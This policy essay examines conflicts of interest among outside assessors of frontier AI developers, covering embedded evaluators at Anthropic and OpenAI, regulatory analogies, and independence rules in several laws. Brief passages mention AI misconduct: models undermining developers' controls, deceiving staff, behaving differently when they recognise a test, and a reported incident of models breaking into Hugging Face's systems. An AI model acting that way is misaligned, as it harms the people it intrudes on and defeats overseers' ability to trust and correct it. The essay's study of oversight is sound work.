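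Some outside assessors review the developer's methods instead of running tests. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it tried to make them as dangerous as possible through further training. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such experiments, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Other developers should also publish their responses to recommendations, so that readers can judge those responses even when the developer makes the final decision.

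### Recent employees as subcontractors

Brundage and colleagues would let people who recently worked for a developer help audit it as subcontractors with a narrow technical role. This is meant to let the audit use their knowledge without giving them control over its conclusions. Leila, for example, could explain how developer D's logs are organised, but she would not choose the tests, rate the seriousness of a flaw or draft the findings.

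Brundage and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the lead auditor could become a front. A firm with no ties to D might sign the report while Leila did the work that mattered. The firm would pass a test of the organisation, and a test of individuals would also miss Leila if it covered only the firm's employees. Any rule on personal ties should therefore treat subcontractors as members of the audit team.

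In financial auditing, US firms must publicly name any other accounting firm that did at least 5 per cent of the hours on an audit. AI auditors could disclose their subcontractors in the same way, but this would be only a partial check because hours are a poor measure of influence. A subcontractor who works 40 hours of a 1,000-hour audit would fall below the threshold, yet those 40 hours might produce the only finding on biological weapons.

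A better test is whether the lead auditor can defend each important finding without Leila present. If the lead cannot explain why a test was adequate, or what result would have changed the conclusion, the finding is Leila's. The firm should then ask another specialist to check it, or publish it under her name and disclose her ties to D alongside it. This would slow the audit, and sometimes no other specialist would be available, but readers would at least know whose judgement they were relying on.

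### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work under those terms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. METR's spring pilot at Anthropic had used only one person.

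METR publishes its own risk assessments. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions but can require METR to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR was entitled to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, so it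 published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since the report concerned the kind of knowledge a competitor would want. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't choose between them without seeing the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement. METR's independence therefore matters more than it would if everyone could check the evidence.

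Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but does not specify whether "evaluators" means people or organisations. METR as an organisation takes no money from AI companies, so it could easily meet the financial part of the rule, but personal ties are a harder problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules like those for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself.

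That probably goes too far, because under the US rules for audit firms, one employee's friendship would not normally disqualify the rest of the organisation. METR could keep people with close friends at Anthropic out of the embedded team, provided it has six others with the right skills. Gyges's other main objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, is stronger. Gyges wrote a month before the October announcement, and METR's right to publish without a veto is a real improvement on what Gyges feared. But that right protects only reports based on access METR has already had. If a harsh report led Anthropic to end the arrangement, METR could say so publicly but would still have to leave.

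### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-level access on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

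| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Much like an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Publication | Risk assessments, with some redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
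| Payment | METR accepts none from AI companies | Apollo's general policy is to charge a market price | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how Transluce, a non-profit research group, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

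The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and a main reason for embedding assessors is to examine risks that arise before release. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived OpenAI's staff, the directors would learn of it, but Transluce could not include it in the public report.

OpenAI can also screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, as well as for security and confidentiality risks. A developer will be good at spotting an assessor who is about to join a rival, but it has little reason to object to one who hopes to join the developer itself. Transluce's own independence policy should cover such cases, but a regulator relying on the report should ask Transluce, not OpenAI, how it chose the team.

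Apollo Research's team will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' controls. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

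This confirmation rule prevents a careless remark from becoming an official finding, but it also weakens one of the main advantages of being in the building. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and no document records it, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined a confirmation and that this limits its conclusions. Readers would not learn what the engineer said.

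Publication delays create a similar problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, included time to fix problems before publication. Time for repairs makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, and security researchers commonly allow 90 days. But frontier models are released every two months or so, so a report delayed by 90 days could appear after the developer had launched its next model. Assessors should be free to immediately publish any finding that nobody could misuse.

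NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and that OpenAI acted voluntarily. The critics are right about access, since Transluce itself makes the same point. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will show whether the restrictions were an initial precaution or are permanent.

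### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation.

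Accenture is also a large customer of Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help other companies adopt Claude. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, though it says the money should come from pooled or government funds once those exist.

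A fee-dependence test would miss most of this. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture as fees over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of that revenue, far below any limit in financial auditing. Faculty would depend on the contract much more than its parent, Accenture, would, just as Arthur Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron much more than the whole firm did.

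The bigger problem is that Accenture profits when its clients adopt Claude. If its evaluators found Claude unsafe for banks, its consultants would have to explain that to banks they had advised to use it. US rules bar a financial auditor from having a direct business relationship with a company it audits, except as a provider of professional services or an ordinary customer. Accenture's use of Claude Code might fit the exception for customers, but a joint effort to sell the audited company's product would not.

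Accenture's role is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own view that evaluators should not depend operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture does not rely on Anthropic alone, since it also has a partnership with OpenAI and could switch to another programming tool. But switching tools across a very large workforce would be expensive.

Testing the individual evaluators would not reveal any of these ties, and keeping Faculty's files away from Accenture's consultants would not remove the shared profits. Accenture could still do useful work because it knows how businesses use Claude and may find failures that a research group would not think to look for. Anthropic should present that work as product improvement and leave independent assurance to organisations that do not sell Claude.

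### Goodfire and ties to a rival

Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, a field called interpretability. In April 2025 it announced a $50 million funding round and named Anthropic among the investors. According to press reports, Anthropic contributed $1 million, which would be 2 per cent of the round and a much smaller share of the company. Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor.

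Anthropic owns a small stake in Goodfire, but Goodfire itself would gain nothing if a harsh report slowed OpenAI down. It would more likely lose OpenAI as a customer, which would also lower the value of Anthropic's stake. Goodfire's incentives would be different if it owned a stake in Anthropic.

Anthropic could still benefit if it persuaded Goodfire to treat OpenAI harshly or to reveal what it had learned there. Delaying a competitor's model by a month could be worth far more than a $1 million investment, so the size of the stake is a poor guide to the motive. The risk depends on whether the stake gives Anthropic any means of influence, such as a board seat or a right to see confidential business information, since a passive investor with neither has very little influence.

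Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, requires assessors to disclose ownership by competitors but does not expressly forbid competitors from controlling them. A sensible rule would close this gap by requiring disclosure of any stake and disqualifying an assessor if a competitor could appoint one of its directors, block its decisions or read its clients' information.

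Developers will check auditors for ties to rivals without much prompting, because they suffer if secrets leak or a report is unfairly harsh. OpenAI presumably knew who had invested in Goodfire when it chose the company. Goodfire's more worrying tie is to OpenAI itself, because the public needs more protection from ties that the developer would welcome. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An employee with 0.1 per cent of Goodfire's shares would have received about $5 million from the sale. Staff may still wonder whether OpenAI will offer again.

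An assessing organisation that is discussing its own sale to a developer should stop assessing that developer, just as an official should step aside from matters involving a company they are negotiating to join. Recusing individuals would not be enough if most of the organisation's staff own shares in it. A contract could also forbid takeover talks during an assessment and for a year afterwards.

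Goodfire's role at OpenAI makes the tie less alarming than it sounds. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to monitor training and correct problems, though Goodfire will publish some of them. This looks like contract work to Mowshowitz. If so, Goodfire does not need to be independent of OpenAI to be useful, but OpenAI should not count it as one of four independent checks. Goodfire would also be a poor choice to judge later whether the problems it helped correct had gone away.

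### Rotation and review by colleagues

Embedded assessors work and socialise with the people they assess, often for months. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotation as a safeguard, which can apply to the person or the organisation, and financial regulators differ on which to require. In the United States, an audit's lead partner must hand over to a colleague after five years, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely. The European Union also requires large listed companies to change the firm, normally after ten years, though member states may allow longer if the company invites competing bids. Changing the partner addresses friendship and stale habits, but only changing the firm addresses its wish to keep the client.

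Five years is far too long a term for an embedded AI assessor, since few of the systems she studied in her first year would still exist. A one-year limit would be reasonable. METR could replace one of its six team members at Anthropic every two months, so that each served for a year and five of the six always knew the systems already. But METR would then need six suitable replacements a year for this one company, and the field is short of such people.

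Apollo Research and Transluce will spend so little time at OpenAI that assessors befriending its staff is a smaller worry than assessors not knowing the company well enough. They would have a different incentive problem if they hoped that the pilots would lead to longer contracts. Transluce already plans a second assessment, and its staff know that OpenAI will decide its terms after reading the first report. Rotating individual assessors would not remove the hope of a longer contract. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address how the prospect of future access affects current evaluations, and the same is true of any disclosure rule.

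Review by colleagues who are not embedded can conflict with the security rules. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could protect their secrets by supervising evaluators and limiting what they take off site. A reviewer at the assessor's own office might then see only the conclusions and redacted evidence, and could do little to check the substance of the work. The agreement should let at least one such reviewer see everything, if necessary in a secure room at the developer's premises, while keeping that person out of the daily work.

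Cooling-off periods can also protect the developer rather than the public. Charnock and colleagues list them partly as a way to keep a developer's secrets from its rivals. OpenAI's agreements have rules on cooling-off periods and on disclosing conflicts. If only the developer can enforce the period, it can waive it to hire the assessor itself, which is the move that would most worry the public. The assessor's employer should have the right to enforce the period and should publish any waiver.

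Disclosure has to cover the right facts, and Bak-Coleman finds that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister works at the developer and offers him a job there, at four times his salary, during the evaluation. He also argues, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), that people move so freely between evaluators, charities and AI companies that the forum's twelve member organisations are less separate than they look. For example, a METR board member used to advise Transluce. That tie would make METR an awkward choice to review Transluce's work, though it has no bearing on bias towards OpenAI.

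### Resident bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, and Bak-Coleman notes their resemblance to resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors also work on site for years, but they are public officials with legal powers that METR does not have.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally places at least two resident inspectors at each operating power plant. Its regulations require the owner to give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to identification and safety rules. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The inspectors may not own shares in companies on the Commission's restricted list, and they normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency,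 which supervises national banks, generally moves the head of a large bank's examination team after five years.

These limits have not prevented every kind of capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve the industry it supervises. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its failures. Staff told Beim that supervisors were too deferential to the banks, and one reported seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks, too quickly for any rotation policy to prevent. Beim relied on a small number of interviews, so his report is evidence that the problem existed but weaker evidence of how common it was.

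In other cases the people on site saw the problem and their agency failed to act. A US Senate investigation found that examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the lender Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008. The agency did not force the bank to correct them, and the bank collapsed in September 2008. Washington Mutual's fees made up 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. Lenders could also change regulators by changing their type of licence. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did this in 2007 and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision.

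The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Commission's inspector general concluded that the delay was driven largely by a wish to limit the owner's financial losses, a motive that does not require a personal tie to the owner.

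Investigators chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often resident supervision fails. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), a more systematic study by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compared state and federal examiners who alternate on a fixed schedule at many state-licensed US banks. Federal examiners lowered the banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The banks could not choose who came when, so the difference must come mainly from the examiners' organisations. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks, and linked the leniency to the greater weight that state agencies gave to the local economy.

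For AI, this suggests alternating organisations as well as people. If METR and a government institute took turns assessing the same developer, each would know that the other would soon examine the same systems, and a persistent difference between their reports would be informative. The developer would have to give both the same access, which nobody can currently force it to do.

### Whose terms

Kalkar and colleagues object to embedded assessment more broadly. They argue that normalising evaluation on frontier companies' terms reinforces a "narrow, developer-centered purpose". The companies decide which assessors to admit and what they may examine, and those decisions shape the public's idea of independent evaluation. Embedded assessors also tend to study the model and the company that built it, whereas many harms depend on how others use the model. Kalkar and colleagues give the example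 of a model that one customer uses to draft emails and another uses to screen job applicants. An assessor at the developer's offices may learn little about how the screening affects applicants.

The case for deeper access is that outside testing misses some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and some risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to sell or supply embedded evaluation, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

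Shorter visits are a poor substitute for embedding an assessor. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had six days at OpenAI and could not query the model involved. An embedded assessor already knows whom to ask, whereas one who arrives after an incident has to negotiate access during a crisis, when the developer has strong reasons to refuse.

Kalkar and colleagues object mainly to the developer's control, while Apollo defends assessors' access, so neither argument defeats the other. Nuclear inspectors have had employee-like access and a legal right to it for decades. Charnock and colleagues recommend terms that would bring AI closer to that model. Assessors would see whatever internal staff doing similar work can see, and developers would have to give reasons for each refusal of access. Assessors would also publish detailed reports at least every quarter.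 Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

Those terms are much better than the ones OpenAI has agreed so far, but a developer could still withdraw from them after a bad report. Until the law gives assessors a right of access, the agreement should make withdrawal difficult. It could run for a fixed term of two years, allow the developer to end it early only for a serious breach such as leaking secrets, and require both sides to publish their reasons if it ends early. A developer that intends to keep its assessors would lose almost nothing by signing it.

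## Independence tests in AI laws

METR works inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research inside OpenAI, because the developers agreed to it. A law can require a developer to accept an outside auditor and can define who counts as independent, but few AI laws have done so. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that recent frontier AI laws generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks, and that Illinois went further in 2026 by requiring independent verification.

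Six enacted laws now include some test of an auditor's independence. The newest are Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), and two California laws from September 2026, *AB 1405* and *SB 813* (texts in CalMatters, 2026).

| Law | Whose ties count | Which ties | Over what period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 rules (enforced since July 2023) | The auditor, who may be a person or a group | Work on the tool; a job with, or financial interest in, its maker or user | Work on the tool: ever. Jobs and finances: during the audit | The audit does not count, and the city can fine the employer |
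| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 (in force) | The auditing organisation | Advice on the matters audited; long service; fees that depend on the result; other conflicts | Advice: 12 months before and after. Service: ten years at most | The organisation may not do the audit |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 (in force, though most high-risk duties start later) | The notified body, its top managers and its assessment staff | Ties to the developer, its competitors or others with an economic interest; making or selling high-risk AI; consultancy | No fixed period | The body can lose its designation |
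| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | The auditor that the developer hires; its staff's ties need only disclosure | A financial interest in either direction; fees that depend on the result | No fixed period | The developer may not hire the auditor, and risks a fine |
| California AB 1405 (from January 2029) | The registered auditor and, for some ties, individuals | Anything likely to impair independence; the auditor's own work; recent jobs; job-seeking | Jobs: 12 months before. Job-seeking: during the audit | Removal from the state register |
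| California SB 813 (criteria due by January 2028) | The independent verification organisation (IVO) | Operational or management dependence; control; fees that depend on the result | No fixed period | The IVO can lose its designation |

None of the six laws mentions an auditor's family or limits how much of an organisation's income may come from one client. Some contain general wording that might cover both, but an auditor would have to guess how a regulator would apply it.

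### New York City's bias audits

Under Local Law 144, an employer in New York City may use an automated tool to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's rules require an auditor who can exercise objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit's scope. They disqualify anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

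Since the auditor may be "a person or group", the same test applies to an individual who works alone and an organisation that sends a team. The rules do not settle whether one employee's shares count as the group's. A saleswoman who distributed the tool can never audit it, but the rules set no cooling-off period for former employees who had nothing to do with the tool. An accountant in that position who left the vendor yesterday could start the audit today.

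This fairly light test suits the audit, which is fairly mechanical. The auditor mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, any auditor working from the same data will get a ratio of 0.75 for women. Auditors still have to make choices about the data, but they have much less room for generous interpretation than someone judging a safety argument.

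A larger weakness is that the employer decides whether the law covers its tool. An employer that publishes no audit never has to show that its auditor was independent. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues found that only 18 of the 391 employers they examined had published one.

### Platform audits and notified bodies in the EU

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, requires those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year (Article 37). The Act is not an AI law, but these audits cover the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, which makes them the nearest thing the EU has to a compulsory AI audit.

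Article 37 tests the organisation. An auditing organisation must have no conflicts of interest with the platform or any company connected to it. It may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months after it. A consultancy that finished advising a platform on its risk assessment in March 2026 could not begin an audit until March 2027. The same organisation may not audit a platform for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result.

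These limits address the problem at Enron, whose auditors also sold advice to the company they were checking. They would not stop Priya's firm, which earns 70 per cent of its income from one developer, from auditing that developer if all that money came from audits. Only the general ban on conflicts of interest could. The rules cover individuals mainly by requiring the audit report to include a declaration of interests.

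Article 31 of the AI Act sets an independence test for the notified bodies that assess some high-risk AI systems, and the test covers more of the organisation than Article 37 does. The body, its top managers and the staff who carry out assessments may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. An exception lets the body use systems that its own operations require. Without this exception, a body might be disqualified for using AI to screen its job applicants.

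Article 31 is also the only one of these rules that explicitly requires independence from the developer's competitors. If Goodfire were a notified body assessing a high-risk system from OpenAI, it would have to explain the stake Anthropic took in it. US lawmakers could usefully copy this provision, although a small passive stake should not always disqualify an auditor.

The article does not mention personal shareholdings or past jobs. A notified body must avoid activities that could conflict with its independence of judgement, but owning shares is not obviously an activity. By contrast, the EU's Medical Device Regulation specifically bars a notified body from assigning staff to assess a former employer for three years. That wait would apply to an engineer who left a manufacturer of AI-assisted scanners, but not to one who left a facial recognition company.

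Article 31's test will matter for few systems, because most high-risk uses go through internal control, without a notified body.

### The ban on financial interests in Illinois

SB 315 is the first US law to require developers of frontier AI to undergo outside audits. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, each developer must hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's safety requirements, including the requirement to follow its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks, but does not certify that the developer's models are safe.

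Under the act's independence test, a developer may not hire a third party if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay for the third party's services, as long as no payment depends on the audit's results. The act does not define "financial interest".

Law firms have mostly repeated this wording without settling whether it covers an individual auditor's shares. It probably does not, unless the auditor works alone. When a developer hires a firm, the third party is the firm, not its employees. A separate clause supports this reading by requiring the audit report to disclose "any conflicts of interest of any personnel involved in the audit". That disclosure would be largely unnecessary if those conflicts already disqualified the firm.

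Tomás could therefore lead the audit of a developer even though his shares in it are worth twice his salary. His non-profit would have to name him in the report, disclose his shares and have him sign the results. The developer must publish the report but may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It would struggle to justify redacting Tomás's shares on those grounds, so the public should learn about them. But readers who learn of a conflict seldom know how much to discount the report, as the experiment with jars of coins showed.

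The ban does not cover past employment either. Leila could audit developer D a week after leaving it, and the firm would at most have to disclose this as a conflict. The ban also does not cover spouses or other relatives.

The test is much stricter about the organisation's own investments, because it sets no minimum holding. An evaluator that owned one share in a developer could not audit that developer, even though the evaluator's lead auditor could own thousands. Epoch AI, which keeps some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, would have to sell any shares it held in a developer before agreeing to audit it. Anthropic could not hire Goodfire as an auditor while Anthropic owned part of Goodfire, but OpenAI could.

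The act is less clear about fees. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reads it as forbidding any financial interest between auditor and developer other than payment for the service. On that reading, an auditor might have to give up consulting work for the developer. But the act allows payment for the third party's "services" without limiting them to the audit, so a consultancy could argue that it may keep such work. Priya's firm passes on either reading if the developer pays it only for audits. Both of the assessors whose conflicts seem most obvious therefore pass, Tomás because his tie is personal and Priya because her firm's tie consists of fees.

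A court could interpret the act more strictly. The act requires an "independent" audit, consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If those are the standards accountants follow when they vouch for a client's claims, members of the audit team and their spouses could not own the client's shares. The Illinois attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, should settle this before developers start hiring auditors.

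The act's penalties fall on the developer, which can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that qualifies, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The act sets no penalty for an auditor that conceals a conflict, even though the auditor is the one that knows what its staff own.

### California's register and its verification organisations

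AB 1405 is the most detailed of the US laws on independence. From January 2029, only auditors registered with California may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor may be a person, a partnership or a corporation.

Under its main test, a registered auditor must turn down an audit if it has any financial, business, employment or other tie to the company that could reasonably be expected to weaken its independence or objectivity. Accenture would very likely fail this test because of its joint business group with Anthropic, whereas the Illinois act leaves unclear whether selling a company's product creates a financial interest in the company.

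Other provisions deal with specific ties:

- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.
- It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a job with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.
- An individual may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

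Leila left D eight months ago. If she worked on the systems under audit, she would have to wait four more months before joining the audit. Her colleagues could do it in the meantime, because the rule recuses her without imputing her conflict to them. If she worked in an unrelated part of D, she could begin at once.

The law is less clear about her $400,000 of shares. Its rules on jobs refer to "an individual", but its main test refers to "the auditor", which suggests that the main test concerns the firm's own interests. A regulator could still conclude that a lead auditor's shares impair her firm's objectivity. AB 1405 also lets California's Government Operations Agency adopt further standards on independence, which could remove the doubt. A rule barring lead auditors and their spouses from holding such shares would be a good start.

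Priya's firm could also have difficulty. Reasonable payment for an audit is not "by itself" a prohibited interest, but that wording allows the argument that it becomes one when it makes up 70 per cent of a firm's income.

Legislators loosened the law as it progressed. In the 2025 version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, an auditor could have no financial interest in the company, with one exception. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from accepting a job with the company within 12 months of completing an audit. Under the enacted law, an individual may not discuss such a job during the audit but can apply the day after it ends, and may have had that in mind throughout. This change is the most regrettable, because credit analysts inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them.

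A licensed accountant or accounting firm satisfies the independence rules by following the profession's own standards, and the agency refers complaints about them to the state's accountancy board. Because those standards cover employees' shareholdings and spouses, an accounting firm's employee could face a stricter personal test than a METR employee doing the same audit.

SB 813 applies its independence test to the organisation. It requires the same agency to decide by January 2028 which auditors qualify as IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses and whether the applicant can reach conclusions free from that company's control. An IVO may charge a reasonable market rate but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. It must manage its conflicts of interest and report each year any changes in its funding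 that affect its independence.

The phrase about dependence omits the word "financial", presumably because the law lets companies pay IVOs. That omission could allow an IVO to earn nearly all its income from one developer. But "operational" dependence might cover ties that a fee test misses, such as METR's reliance on free tokens from developers and Accenture's large-scale use of Anthropic's programming tool. The agency will have to decide how much of this dependence is acceptable, and it should ask whether the assessor could keep working if the developer cut off its access.

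The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO, but early drafts gave developers a strong incentive to do so. One draft would have given a certified developer a defence against liability for harm, and a later one would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. This makes a lenient audit less valuable to developers, which reduces the pressure on an IVO to provide one.

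MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. For now, California has rules about who may audit AI but no general requirement that frontier developers allow audits.

### New York's RAISE Act does not require an audit

Published accounts differ on whether New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires an audit. Mondaq lists an annual independent audit among the act's requirements, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* also mentions audit obligations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the act does not require an audit.

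Latham & Watkins are right. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the original text and replaced it with a version with no audit requirement. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It must also report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. Neither duty obliges the developer to use outside evaluators, and the act does not test the independence of those it does use. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, lists no section on audits either.

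The confusion probably comes from earlier drafts. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the bill originally required developers to hire outside auditors, but that the final version does not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise describes the amended law as being about transparency and governance.

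State senator Andrew Gounardes tried to restore the audit in May by introducing the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. Until 2029, a developer could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, it could use only state-accredited verifiers, and the state could temporarily ban employees who left a verifier from working for frontier developers.

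The bill's ban on financial stakes appears in the paragraph about the period before 2029, so it could lapse just as accreditation becomes compulsory. Regulators could write the ban into their accreditation rules, but it would be better for the legislature to make it permanent.

### Federal bills and drafts

Congress has not enacted any of the federal proposals. Kalkar and colleagues summarise several plans for IVOs, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) covers the SAFE AI Act.

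| Proposal | Stage | Who would assess developers | Main safeguard for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | IVOs, twice a year | A licence from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026, since revised | IVOs, every six months | A licence through the Department of Commerce |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Public employment |
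| Anthropic's draft | Leaked October 2026 | Evaluators without a licence | No licence to lose |

Under a licensing system, the government can withdraw an organisation's licence if the organisation develops a conflict of interest. This works best for ties that belong to the organisation, such as consulting contracts or shared ownership. Withdrawing the licence because one individual owns shares in the audited company would be far too harsh, so a licensing body would also need rules on recusal.

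The Great American AI Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might persuade more organisations to enter the field, but it would also protect an IVO that carelessly missed a serious danger. If IVOs can't be sued for careless work, the licensing body has to check the quality of that work.

The SAFE AI Act would change who employs the assessor. If its evaluators were federal employees, they would be covered by the criminal law on officials' financial interests and the one-year rule on former employers, so Congress would not have to write a new independence test for individual evaluators. Their agency would not depend on developers' fees, though it could still face political pressure to approve a favoured company's model. Transformer reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

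Anthropic's draft relies least on licensing. The Next Web reported in October that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could then choose an evaluator whose independence no public body had approved. The draft would override some state laws, but after critics objected, Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

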